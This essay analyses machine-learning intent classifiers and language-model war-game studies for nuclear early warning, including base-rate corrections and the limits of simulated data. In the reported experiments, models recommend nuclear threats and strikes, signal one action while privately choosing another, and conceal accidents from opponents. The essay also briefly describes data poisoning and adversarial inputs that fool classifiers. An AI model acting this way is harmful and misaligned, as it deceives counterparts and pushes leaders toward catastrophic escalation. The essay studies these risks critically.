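Falcone explains machine learning with a program that learns to find cancer from scans that doctors have already diagnosed. A biopsy can settle most disputes about a diagnosis, but no comparable test exists for an opponent's intention. A label for intention records what an analyst believed, so the classifier learns to reproduce the analyst's judgment.

Most public research on intention recognition concerns aircraft. Teng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A GRU-Based Method for Predicting Intention of Aerial Targets*, trained a neural network on simulated drone combat. Each of 10,000 samples held 12 readings, taken half a second apart, of 16 quantities such as altitude, distance and whether the radar was on. A computer used rules to label each sample with one of seven intentions, including attack, feint, surveillance and retreat, and experts corrected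 the ambiguous labels. The network predicted the label correctly 89.7 per cent of the time, which measures how well it reproduces the rules and the experts' corrections.

Feints show the difficulty best because they are supposed to look like attacks. The network sometimes confused the two, but if it could usually tell them apart from six seconds of speed, distance and radar readings, the simulated feints can't have been very deceptive.

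Newer work still has this problem. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, found no public dataset, so they generated their own. Their system identifies the type of aircraft, then applies predefined rules to classify it as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. It scores 93 per cent on intent. They note that earlier studies each used a different simulated battle and a different definition of intent, so nobody can compare the scores directly.

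In *Cue-Grounded Flight-Intent Understanding from Cinematic Air-Combat Scenes*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) sensibly assume that motion alone does not reveal a pilot's purpose. They assembled 3,958 clips from Chinese air-combat films and television programmes. An AI model drafted a label and an explanation for each clip, and people revised them. In a second review of 602 clips, the reviewers agreed with 82.4 per cent of the draft labels. The best classifier matched the final labels 89.6 per cent of the time. Xiang and colleagues present this as a study of film scenes. In a film, the script determines what the pilot intends and the director wants the audience to notice it, whereas a real opponent often wants to hide their intentions.

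Having more analysts label each case can reduce some errors. If five analysts judge a case independently and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time, a majority vote is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. But if all five learned the same theory of the opponent and misjudge the same cases, the vote is still wrong 20 per cent of the time. A classifier that copies their labels perfectly will also be wrong 20 per cent of the time, however many cases they label.

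Inverse reinforcement learning does not need such labels. A program observes what someone does and searches for preferences that would make those actions sensible. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the method can learn attackers' preferences from computer logs. Hackers attack often and leave records of each step, but a nuclear opponent has so far only refrained from nuclear attack, which is consistent with many different sets of preferences.

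### Simulated attacks and the doctrine behind them

Developers can simulate as many attacks as they want. They study the opponent's doctrine, or what they believe it to be, and write a program that produces thousands of variations on the attack that doctrine describes. They train the classifier on most of these and test it on the rest. A high score shows that the classifier recognises attacks made by this program, but the procedure doesn't check whether those attacks resemble what the opponent would do.

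Suppose the designers believe that any nuclear attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, and they train and test their classifier on simulated attacks of that size. It detects 99 per cent of them but almost no attacks with five missiles, because it has learned to treat small numbers as noise. If a quarter of real attacks would begin with a limited strike, the true detection rate is about 74 per cent, and if all of them would, it is close to zero. The test result is 99 per cent in either case. Petrov relied on the same premise about five missiles, but unlike the classifier, he could explain his reasoning and someone could argue with him.

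An early example is *Hostile Intent Identification by Movement Pattern Analysis* (2015), which describes a neural network for a simulated maritime radar. The network correctly classified the hostility of every object in the tenth of the data held back for testing. In the simulation, it detected attacks whenever their pattern resembled those in the training set. Testing it on attacks that followed different patterns would have been harder and more useful.

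Generating more data doesn't remove the circularity. *IH-TCGAN*, published in 2023, makes additional data for intention recognition using a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces artificial examples and another is trained to distinguish them from the originals. This can help a classifier that has too few examples to learn a pattern. But the new examples imitate the old ones, so they contain no further information about how an opponent behaves.

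*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) explains that simulated data are sound for missiles, aircraft and ships because engineers understand their mechanics and can test a simulation against the real thing. They can do neither for almost any social or political question. A simulated missile track may therefore be excellent data for training software to predict where a missile will land, but poor data for training it to predict whether anyone will fire one.

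### Unusual behaviour

Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks, because the system learns what is normal from past observations and reports departures from it. Mishra and Reiner describe predictive tools that could analyse nuclear deployments and the disposition of forces to warn of threats or escalation. If such a tool uses anomaly detection, it treats past activity as safe because no attack followed, and flags anything new as a possible threat.

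An opponent might usually have four missile submarines at sea, with a standard deviation of one. A system that reports any count more than three standard deviations from the average would then report a new autumn exercise with eight submarines, but not an attack with the usual four. If the developers retrained the system after a few years of these exercises, it would treat eight submarines in autumn as normal, and an attack that started from the exercise would be harder to detect than before.

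Bayes' rule shows the underlying fault. An anomaly detector estimates how probable a signal is in peacetime, but not how probable it is before an attack. If a pattern appears in one peacetime week in 1,000 and is equally rare before an attack, its likelihood ratio is 1, so the alarm shows that something unusual has happened but doesn't make an attack any more likely. A Soviet anomaly detector could have correctly flagged Able Archer 83 as different from earlier exercises without helping analysts judge whether NATO meant to attack.

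Anomalies are also common when a system monitors many quantities at once. If it tracks 200 independent quantities and each has a one in 1,000 chance of looking abnormal on a given day, the system will raise at least one alarm on 18 per cent of days. McDonnell and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that gives too much weight to routine changes in an opponent's force movements and passes its result to a second program, which gives leaders strategic warning.

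### Correcting the score for rare attacks

Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks. If only one training case in 10,000 were an attack, the classifier could be right 99.99 per cent of the time by never reporting an attack. Balancing the data prevents this, but the classifier's scores then reflect a 50 per cent attack rate.

Let s be the classifier's score, t the share of attacks in the training data and d their share among the cases the system will meet in use. The corrected probability of an attack is

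P = s × (d / t) / [s × (d / t) + (1 − s) × (1 − d) / (1 − t)]

If the score is 99 per cent, t is 0.5 and d is 1 in 10,000, the numerator is 0.99 × 0.0002 = 0.000198 and the denominator is 0.000198 + (0.01 × 1.9998) = 0.020196. Dividing the first by the second gives a 0.98 per cent probability of an attack.

If 100 cases in a million are attacks, a classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time about both attacks and non-attacks will detect 99 of the attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms. About one in 100 of its attack reports will be correct.

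The correction greatly changes the published results for the aircraft network. Teng and colleagues report that 82.3 per cent of the samples the network labelled as attacks were attacks, and that it found 90.6 per cent of all attacks. Attacks made up 18 per cent of the data. If the test samples had the same mix, the false-alarm rate was about 4 per cent and the likelihood ratio of an "attack" label was about 21. Where one case in 10,000 is an attack, only 0.2 per cent of the network's attack reports would be correct, down from 82 per cent.

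A corrected figure of 1 per cent can still justify a minor precaution such as starting the bombers' engines, because it is far above the threshold given earlier for that step. It is far below any sensible threshold for launching missiles. An officer who accepted the uncorrected figure of 99 per cent would see no difference between the two decisions.

The correction works only if the scores are accurate for the training mix, and if real attacks and real non-attacks look like the ones in training. It also requires d, the prior probability of an attack. If an officer thinks a crisis has raised d to one in 100, the correction turns the 99 per cent score into a 50 per cent chance of attack. The classifier cannot supply d, because the developers chose the share of attacks in its training data.

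### Deception and changes of doctrine

An opponent who knows that someone is collecting data on him can influence what they learn. The submarine commander in the example could hold his autumn exercise every year until the other side stops reacting. This requires no access to the other side's computers. Falcone discusses more technical methods, such as inserting false examples into the training data or constructing an input that fools the finished classifier. In a 2015 experiment that he cites, an image-recognition network identified visual static as a lion with 99.99 per cent confidence. Opponents still have the same reason to attack these networks, although the networks have changed since then.

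Probasco and colleagues add that some adversaries are better than others at avoiding collection. Their absence from the data can then look like inactivity. Falcone's example is a Chinese missile submarine that satellites have not seen in port. Before training begins, someone has to decide whether the program should count it as an armed submarine on patrol. Counting it exaggerates the threat if it has no working missiles, while leaving it out understates the threat if the missiles are ready sooner than expected.

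An opponent can also mislead a model unintentionally, by changing its behavior. Probasco and colleagues recall that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Military habits can change as abruptly. A classifier trained on the Soviet missile submarines of the 1970s would have kept flagging their much higher readiness in the 1980s as unusual long after it had become routine. The outbreak of war would be a much larger change, and it would come when leaders most needed the system to work.

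One remedy is to give more weight to recent evidence. Bhutia and colleagues' system combines evidence over time, but discards the old evidence and starts again when new evidence conflicts with it too strongly. This is reasonable in an air battle, where a pilot can turn hostile within seconds. In nuclear warning it would mean discarding months of evidence of peaceful behaviour because of a few alarming minutes, much like the "ahistorical" leader in RAND's checklist. The conflict may come from a faulty sensor rather than a change of mind, and the system's designers have to decide which explanation it should treat as more likely.

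### Where learning helps

The case for learned systems is strongest for physical signals. Rockets, satellites and natural sources of heat provide many examples, and engineers can usually establish afterwards what each one was. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that AI can recognise patterns faster in early-warning data. Falcone expects that fewer false tracks would also make officers more vigilant, because people who see many false alarms examine each one less carefully.

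If a learned filter removed nine in ten of the false alarms from the hypothetical sensor used earlier, without losing any real attacks, the sensor's likelihood ratio would rise from 950 to 9,500. At one judgement every ten minutes, the officer would see about five false alarms a year instead of 53. In a crisis where the prior probability of attack was one in a thousand, an alarm would mean a 90 per cent chance of attack instead of 49. Bhutia and colleagues also design their classifier to report uncertainty when the evidence conflicts, which seems better than requiring a definite answer.

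Learning can also help with indicators, but only partly. Years of observation can show how often car parks fill up or bombers disperse in peacetime, and which of these signs tend to occur together. The KGB's list of 292 indicators would have been much more useful with such figures. They provide the denominator of each likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the sign in peacetime, but the probability of seeing it when the opponent is preparing to attack remains a matter of judgement.

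Two incidents described earlier illustrate this limit. A classifier trained on many spent rocket bodies might well have prevented the radar error of October 1979. When Soviet submarines launched missiles in March 1980, better classification would only have confirmed the launches sooner. It could not have shown that they were part of a training exercise, except by assuming that launches resembling past exercises are harmless.

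*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes American plans to integrate nuclear command, control and communications with a joint command network in which AI organises and analyses incoming information. An officer may soon see "ballistic missile, 95 per cent" next to "hostile intent, 95 per cent", although engineers can check only the first figure against real launches. Probasco and colleagues suggest wording that would make the difference clear. Instead of announcing a 90 per cent chance of an uprising, a system should report that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators. A system could not report such a figure for a nuclear attack, because there are no past cases to count.

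## Language models that advise on or play the opponent

A language model has learned to continue whatever text it receives, so an analyst can describe a crisis in ordinary words and ask a question about it, without needing cases labelled "attack" or "exercise". The analyst can ask what their own side should do, and good advice depends on a forecast of how the opponent will react, even if the model doesn't state one. The analyst can also tell the model that it is the opponent's president and ask for its next move, in which case the whole answer is an adversary model.

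Language models can fail in different ways when they advise on the opponent than when they play the opponent. A model might forecast the opponent well and still recommend something reckless, or it might give sensible advice but poorly imitate a risk-taking leader.

### Simulated foreign leaders

The clearest public example of impersonation is a CIA chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The agency had spent two years developing it by January 2025, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. The chatbot helps analysts build profiles of leaders from secret intelligence and public information in order to predict their behaviour. Nover, in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders*, quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, praising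 the tool as an app that the CIA could deploy quickly and cheaply. It is much harder to check whether a virtual president answers as the real one would, because nobody can ask the real one the same questions and expect an honest reply.

RAND's Ivans also stood in for foreign leaders, but a specialist who disagreed with an Ivan's decision could trace it to a rule. An analyst can ask a language model to explain its answer, but the explanation is more generated text and may not reflect how the model arrived at that answer.

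Using a chatbot to play a leader can also be circular. Suppose analysts believe that a leader would back down under pressure, write this into his profile and give the profile to a chatbot. The chatbot's answer, in the role of the leader, is that he would back down. If it would have given the same answer whether or not the profile was right, the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it repeats the analysts' opinion without providing evidence for it. The exercise could still be useful if it revealed a contradiction in the profile or an implication the analysts had not considered.

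### Language models as rival leaders

The first published experiments used simpler set-ups. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reviews three from 2024. Rivera and colleagues gave models control of invented nations, and most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, in rare cases using nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China war game without nuclear options. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, changed the models' decisions. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) adds that the models in Lamparth's game could not represent meaningful differences between opponents, which would be a serious fault in a simulated foreign leader.

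Payne's experiment is the most detailed so far. He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while State Beta had 347 warheads and a far larger army. This balance was loosely based on the one between the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

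On each turn, a model assessed the situation and the opponent's credibility, then forecast the opponent's next action. It then signaled what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to act on its forecast without seeing the other's choice.

The models chose from 30 actions on an escalation ladder, which Payne adapted from the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Each action had a score, but the models saw only a verbal description of it.

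| Score | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic gestures of restraint |
| 0 | Return to the positions held before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, a demonstration explosion and a nuclear threat |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes of increasing size |
| 850 and 950 | A threat to destroy cities, then a final warning |
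| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war against the capital and population centres |

The side with the higher score on a turn generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. In nine games, the models were told only that play would end after 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

Payne's prompts also described the opponent to each leader. Alpha's intelligence briefing described Beta's leader as erratic and dangerously tolerant of risk, while Beta's described Alpha's leader as inexperienced and obsessed with his credibility. So when a model forecast aggression, the forecast could have come from the briefing rather than from the opponent's actions.

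### How well the models forecast each other

Payne compared each forecast with the action that followed.

| Model making the forecast | Average error, in points | Average bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

Payne calls the models generally accurate, but the ladder's uneven steps make the scores hard to interpret. At the lower end, 85 points roughly covers the distance from recalling an ambassador to all-out conventional war, but higher up it is less than the single step from a demonstration explosion to the final warning. A forecast of border incursions counts as correct to within 50 points even if the opponent bombs installations deep inside the country. Payne also does not compare the models with a simple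 rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat his last move, so it is unclear how much insight the scores reflect.

The large errors matter more than the averages. Across the three models, about one forecast in eleven was at least 200 points too low, and some of these errors decided games. In one 12-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". Claude forecast a demonstration explosion, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

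Gemini made a similar mistake in a game in which each leader believed that defeat would destroy his regime. GPT-5.2 had mostly shown restraint for 18 turns, and on turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. Gemini forecast all-out conventional war for the next turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes.

Eighteen turns without such an attack cannot distinguish a peaceful opponent from one who plans to strike as the deadline approaches, because both would behave the same way during those turns. If Gemini had initially assigned a 10 per cent probability to the second kind of opponent, the quiet turns would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability would still be 10 per cent. A forecaster who simply counted the quiet turns, however, might put the chance of an attack on the next turn at about 5 per cent. The same problem arises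 in predicting a real leader's behaviour from decades of restraint.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently when time was short. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with a deadline, and its average action rose from 78 points to 200. Payne attributes the change mainly to the deadline but acknowledges that he cannot fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario, because the games with deadlines included those about a feared first strike and the survival of a regime.

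The transcripts also contain what looks like mirror-imaging. At low levels of conflict Claude usually did what it had signalled, but at higher levels it went further than its signals in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", as though Claude had failed to control itself. Payne reads this explanation as projection by GPT-5.2, whose own reasoning put a high value on consistency and restraint and did not consider that Claude might be exceeding its signals on purpose.

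The largest gap in this evidence is that the models forecast only one another. They were trained on similar kinds of text and played under the same rules. A perfect score would show that one language model can predict another, but not whether either could predict a person.

### Nuclear use, concessions and accidents

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450 points, which Payne labels tactical nuclear use, and in 16 at least one side reached 850. He concludes that the "nuclear taboo", the norm against any use of nuclear weapons, hardly restrained the models. The count of 20 probably overstates how often they used the weapons, because it appears to depend only on the score, and the actions at 850 and 950 points are only threats. A model that went straight to threatening cities would count as having reached the level for tactical use.

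The prompts also pushed hard in that direction. In the scenario about a feared first strike, leaders read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini accepted this and chose strategic nuclear war by turn 4, the only time in the tournament that a model deliberately did so. Given the same warning, Claude noted that it had only moderate confidence in its intelligence, began by pulling its forces back to their original positions, and eventually won.

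No model chose any of the eight concessions, the options below zero, in the 21 games. The mildest action chosen was a return to the original positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules discouraged concessions. The side with the lower score lost ground, so a concession during an enemy assault made defeat more likely. Several scenarios also included warnings that leaders who backed down would lose their allies or invite challenges around the world. A real leader might get something in return for a concession, such as the secret withdrawal of an enemy missile, but the game could not represent such a bargain.

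Chance caused some of the most extreme outcomes. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action (125 points or more), the program could randomly replace it with one that was one to three steps higher. The probability of such an accident was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on whether the model had just rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. An accident was therefore three times as likely after a high rating as after a low one. At 10 per cent a turn, ten nuclear-level turns give a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

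GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times by accident. In one game it had chosen the final warning, where an accident of any size leads to strategic nuclear war. In the other game, about regime survival, it had chosen tactical strikes, and an accident escalated that choice by three steps, the maximum. Counting these outcomes as decisions to destroy the other country would overstate how far GPT-5.2 chose to escalate.

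Only the side that had the accident knew about it. That side was prompted to consider telling its opponent, but no model did, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the human habit of explaining other people's actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances. Opponents were usually right to assume that Claude's escalation was deliberate, because accidents happened on at most 15 per cent of nuclear-level turns and Claude exceeded its signals far more often. GPT-5.2 exceeded its signals on only about a tenth of all turns, so an accident would often have been a reasonable explanation when it did.

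### Asking the same question for nine countries

Jensen and colleagues used short scenarios instead of a long game to gain more control over the question. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping other states from acquiring them. Each scenario describes a situation facing "Actor A", which the researchers replaced with the name of a country. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model recommended one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

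The models recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of these answers but recommended nuclear threats much more often. The combined share of threats and use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

How often the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use varied even more with the name of the acting state. They did so in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States, the lowest figure. France came out close to Russia, and China just below Britain, so the ranking does not divide Western states from the rest.

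In this experiment the model is formally an adviser to North Korea. An American planner could ask it the same question to find out what North Korea might do, and the model would then be playing the opponent. But it was asked what the state should do, which may differ from what its leader will do. The planner would also be badly wrong to read the 31 per cent as the chance of a North Korean nuclear strike, because most of those answers were threats.

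Jensen and colleagues decline to call the gap between countries a bias because there is no neutral standard for how often each state ought to make nuclear threats. Some of the differences may be strategically appropriate. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so advice to Pakistan that ignored this policy would be poor. In a small sample of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

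This is a sound reason for caution, but it does not show that the models are right about North Korea. The gap could come from knowledge of the country's strategy or from the way people write about it. If English-language articles focus on North Korean threats and rarely mention the crises in which its leaders held back, a model could learn an exaggerated picture. The study's design cannot distinguish between these explanations. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often for North Korea, but their agreement is weak evidence if they all learned from similar articles. The exception, Claude, recommended nuclear options more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea, and its rate for North Korea was the lowest of any model. A planner's picture of North Korea would therefore depend partly on which company's model he used.

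The answer an officer receives would also depend partly on chance, because a language model usually selects each word partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For the Chinese model DeepSeek, this happened on 42 per cent of prompts. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of its answers to a question, and five officers each ask it once, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will receive that recommendation. An officer who sees only his own answer has no reason to suspect that the others differ.

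A model can answer consistently and still recommend nuclear use. Gemini gave the same answer in all five runs on 72 per cent of escalation prompts, more than any other model, and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. Restraint in a crisis also does not necessarily carry over to other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios and never recommended nuclear use, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

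The researchers also added sentences to the escalation scenarios stating that the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. This effect is much smaller than the one Payne reports for deadlines, perhaps because one added passage puts less pressure on a model than a long game it is about to lose.

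Five fixed answers leave out much of what a government does in a crisis, such as consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more information. When the researchers repeated a sample of prompts with a "none of the above" option, the models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers, usually to combine the original options or attach conditions to one of them. They chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, each time to propose conditional cooperation. In the main arms control results, those answers had been limited to yes or no.

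### The language of the question

Jensen and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) varies the language. Nine models advised a fictional state, Alpha, in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, so it could destroy its rival, Beta, without risk of retaliation. The prompt described the contest as an academic game, stated that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Each model answered 30 times for every combination of four languages and three situations (Alpha losing, level or far ahead).

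When Alpha was far ahead and would win without attacking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. When Alpha could win only by launching, the language hardly affected Sonnet's launch rate. When Alpha was far ahead, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of English runs, 13 per cent of Japanese ones, and every French and Portuguese one. A change of language can therefore make a model more or less likely to launch. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

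Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language the model had to reason in, using Sonnet and the situation where Alpha was far ahead.

| Language of the prompt | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language of reasoning mattered much more than the language of the prompt. A poor translation cannot explain the fall in launches from 93 to 37 per cent of runs, because the English prompt was identical in both columns. More surprisingly, the original English prompt had led to launches in only 40 per cent of runs, and adding an instruction to write out all analysis in English raised this to 93 per cent. An official might add such an instruction for convenience without knowing that it could more than double the number of launches.

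When Sonnet reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up moral consequences that the prompt had not mentioned. Another Claude model, Opus 4.6, said in one Japanese answer that "a nation that chooses genocide to win is not qualified for victory". Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, and points to a family of Japanese words for people and objects that survived the atomic bombs. This is plausible but unproven, since the companies do not disclose their training data and none of the models mentioned Hiroshima. In English, Sonnet launched in one of the 13 runs that contained moral language and in 11 of the 17 that did not. The moral language may have caused the restraint, or both may have come from something else in the model.

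Beta could not retaliate, so the experiment tests an adviser's own inclinations, not how well it understands an opponent. The result still matters to an analyst simulating a foreign leader, because the choice between English and the leader's own language may change how willing the simulated leader seems to use nuclear weapons. Using the leader's language would not necessarily make the simulation more accurate, since the leader may not share the attitudes most common in text written in that language.

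### From experiments to real systems

Officials have good reasons to doubt that these results apply to real decision-support systems. Pranay Vaddi, a former director of arms control policy at the US National Security Council, calls war-game scenarios "sometimes contrived" in ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI*. He explains that if organisers want to study how to restore deterrence after a nuclear strike, they need somebody to launch one. He also says that some people simply like to pretend to use nuclear weapons. Models trained on accounts of war games could have picked up the same habits, and may also have memorised how particular crises ended.

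The results for GPT-5.2, which took part in all three experiments, show how much depends on the design.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, without a deadline | A nuclear-armed opponent and plenty of time | Reached 450 points in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same opponent and certain defeat if it was behind when time ran out | Reached 450 points in every game |
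| Jensen and colleagues | A short description of a crisis facing a named country | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | An opponent that could not retaliate, in the last round of a game | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs, depending on language and situation |

These figures measure different things, but they make it hard to call GPT-5.2 either hawkish or dovish. Each figure measures how the model responded to one set of instructions, and a military system would have different instructions.

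Most of the results also cannot be marked right or wrong. If a model is told that the enemy will launch within hours and that the side that strikes first will survive, a recommendation to strike may follow logically. The fault then lies in trusting the warning, and whether to trust it depends on the prior and the sensors. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, so they cannot tell whether 10 per cent for the United States is more or less than American officials would recommend. Payne's forecasts can be checked against later actions, but those actions came from other language models.

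All three experiments used general-purpose models. A defence ministry might give a model secret reports, special instructions and access to other software, any of which could make its answers better or worse. Jensen and colleagues therefore want each complete system tested separately. This uncertainty weakens any claim that the experiments show how existing military systems behave, and equally any assurance that those systems are safe because a newer or better-instructed model would do better.

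They reply to the broader objection by arguing that models can influence nuclear decisions without making any. States' promises of human control still allow a staff officer to ask a language model what North Korea will probably do, or to have it draft the options that planners compare. If the model readily suggests nuclear threats, more of those threats may reach the list of options, and a president choosing from that list would not know why they were there. None of the three experiments measured this effect on people, but the reply depends only on staff sometimes using what the model gives them.

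Vaddi thinks AI could help by combining intelligence faster and suggesting which targets no longer matter to the president's political aim, leaving more time for the decision. He and his fellow guest Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on Russian nuclear weapons, spent much of their time in government writing playbooks for possible crises. Vaddi thinks AI might provide a reasonable first draft of these playbooks. He would still involve people, because people make the decisions on both sides and he regards the use of nuclear weapons as a political decision that depends on a president's own judgement.

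Payne makes the more ambitious case that models could help planners explore how a crisis might escalate by playing thousands of games across many scenarios, which would be impossibly expensive with human players. He says researchers must first establish where the models reason as people do and where they don't. They could compare the models with human players and with history for conventional bargaining or the early stages of a crisis. But for the decision to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power, the only comparison is with human war games, and it is uncertain whether players in those games behave like leaders.

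Without that comparison, the games are better at suggesting possibilities than at estimating probabilities. A planner reading Payne's transcripts might consider for the first time that an opponent could show restraint for 18 turns and then strike just before a deadline, even if no human leader has ever done so. He could then ask his intelligence staff what deadlines the real opponent faces. But if he ran a simulated North Korean leader 1,000 times and it threatened nuclear war in 310 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's rate would be about 28 to 34 per cent. More runs would narrow that interval but provide no further evidence about how the real leader would behave.

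## How errors about the opponent combine and reach the decision-maker

An officer who receives a nuclear warning relies on several models of the opponent at once, including the intelligence estimates that inform his prior and the summary his staff gives him. An error at one stage becomes an input to the next, where it may grow or cancel out another error.

### Four errors and their directions

| Error | What the analyst does | Effect on the estimated threat |
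|---|---|---|
| Mirror-imaging | Assumes that the opponent sees and values things as he does himself | Too high or too low, depending on how the two sides differ |
| Reading hostility into capability | Treats the power to attack as a sign of the wish to attack | Too high |
| Treating old doctrine as current | Expects the opponent to act on plans he made years ago | Too low if he has since become readier to strike, too high if he has become less ready |
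| Reporting a single outcome | Passes on the likeliest explanation and drops the others | Too low if a dangerous explanation is dropped, too high if a harmless one is |

Mirror-imaging has pushed American estimates in both directions. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* reports that in 1955 analysts forecast nearly 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960. They assumed that the Soviet Union would want a bomber fleet like America's, although the Soviets had little experience of long-range bombing. Later forecasts of a huge Soviet missile force used American industrial capacity to estimate Soviet output. The Soviet Union built neither force, and its leaders decided that about 200 intercontinental missiles would be enough for the early 1960s.

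Robert McNamara, US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, assumed that Soviet leaders built weapons mainly in reaction to American ones, so American restraint might lead to Soviet restraint. When American forces levelled off in the late 1960s, the Soviet Union kept building. Mirror-imaging, which had exaggerated the Soviet threat in the 1950s, led to underestimates of it in the 1960s.

James Schlesinger, a RAND strategist who became defense secretary in 1973, pictured a slower opponent whose military services protected their own budgets. The Strategy Bridge credits this approach with more reliable assessments. But a theory of how a particular country behaves can go out of date too. The Soviet army controlled the country's long-range missiles until 1960 and had little interest in them, which helps explain why the country had so few. An analyst who kept using that explanation after a separate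 missile force took over would have underestimated the buildup that followed.

Soviet analysts inferred hostile intent from capabilities, and VRYAN was designed to do the same. They also got some of the capabilities wrong. The Pershing II, which NATO began deploying in West Germany in late 1983, had a range of 1,800 kilometres and could not reach Moscow from there. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that Warsaw Pact sources gave it a range of 2,500 kilometres and a warhead that could penetrate the ground. The 700-kilometre error made the Pershing II look like a weapon for killing the Soviet leadership, and by Soviet calculations the missile probably cut Moscow's warning of a first strike to about eight minutes.

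Until the late 1970s, Soviet doctrine was generally that a nuclear war would develop in stages, with several days to bring the forces to full readiness. By the mid-1980s, a classified Soviet discussion described the crisis before a war as potentially lasting only a few hours. An analyst who still expected days of preparation would have been wrongly reassured by seeing none.

### The American estimates of 1984

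In May and August 1984, US intelligence agencies issued two Special National Intelligence Estimates, joint assessments for the president and his advisers, on the Soviet talk of war and the unusual military activity of the preceding months. The analysts stated in both that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States". They interpreted the talk of war as propaganda against American policy. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called the estimates "overconfident".

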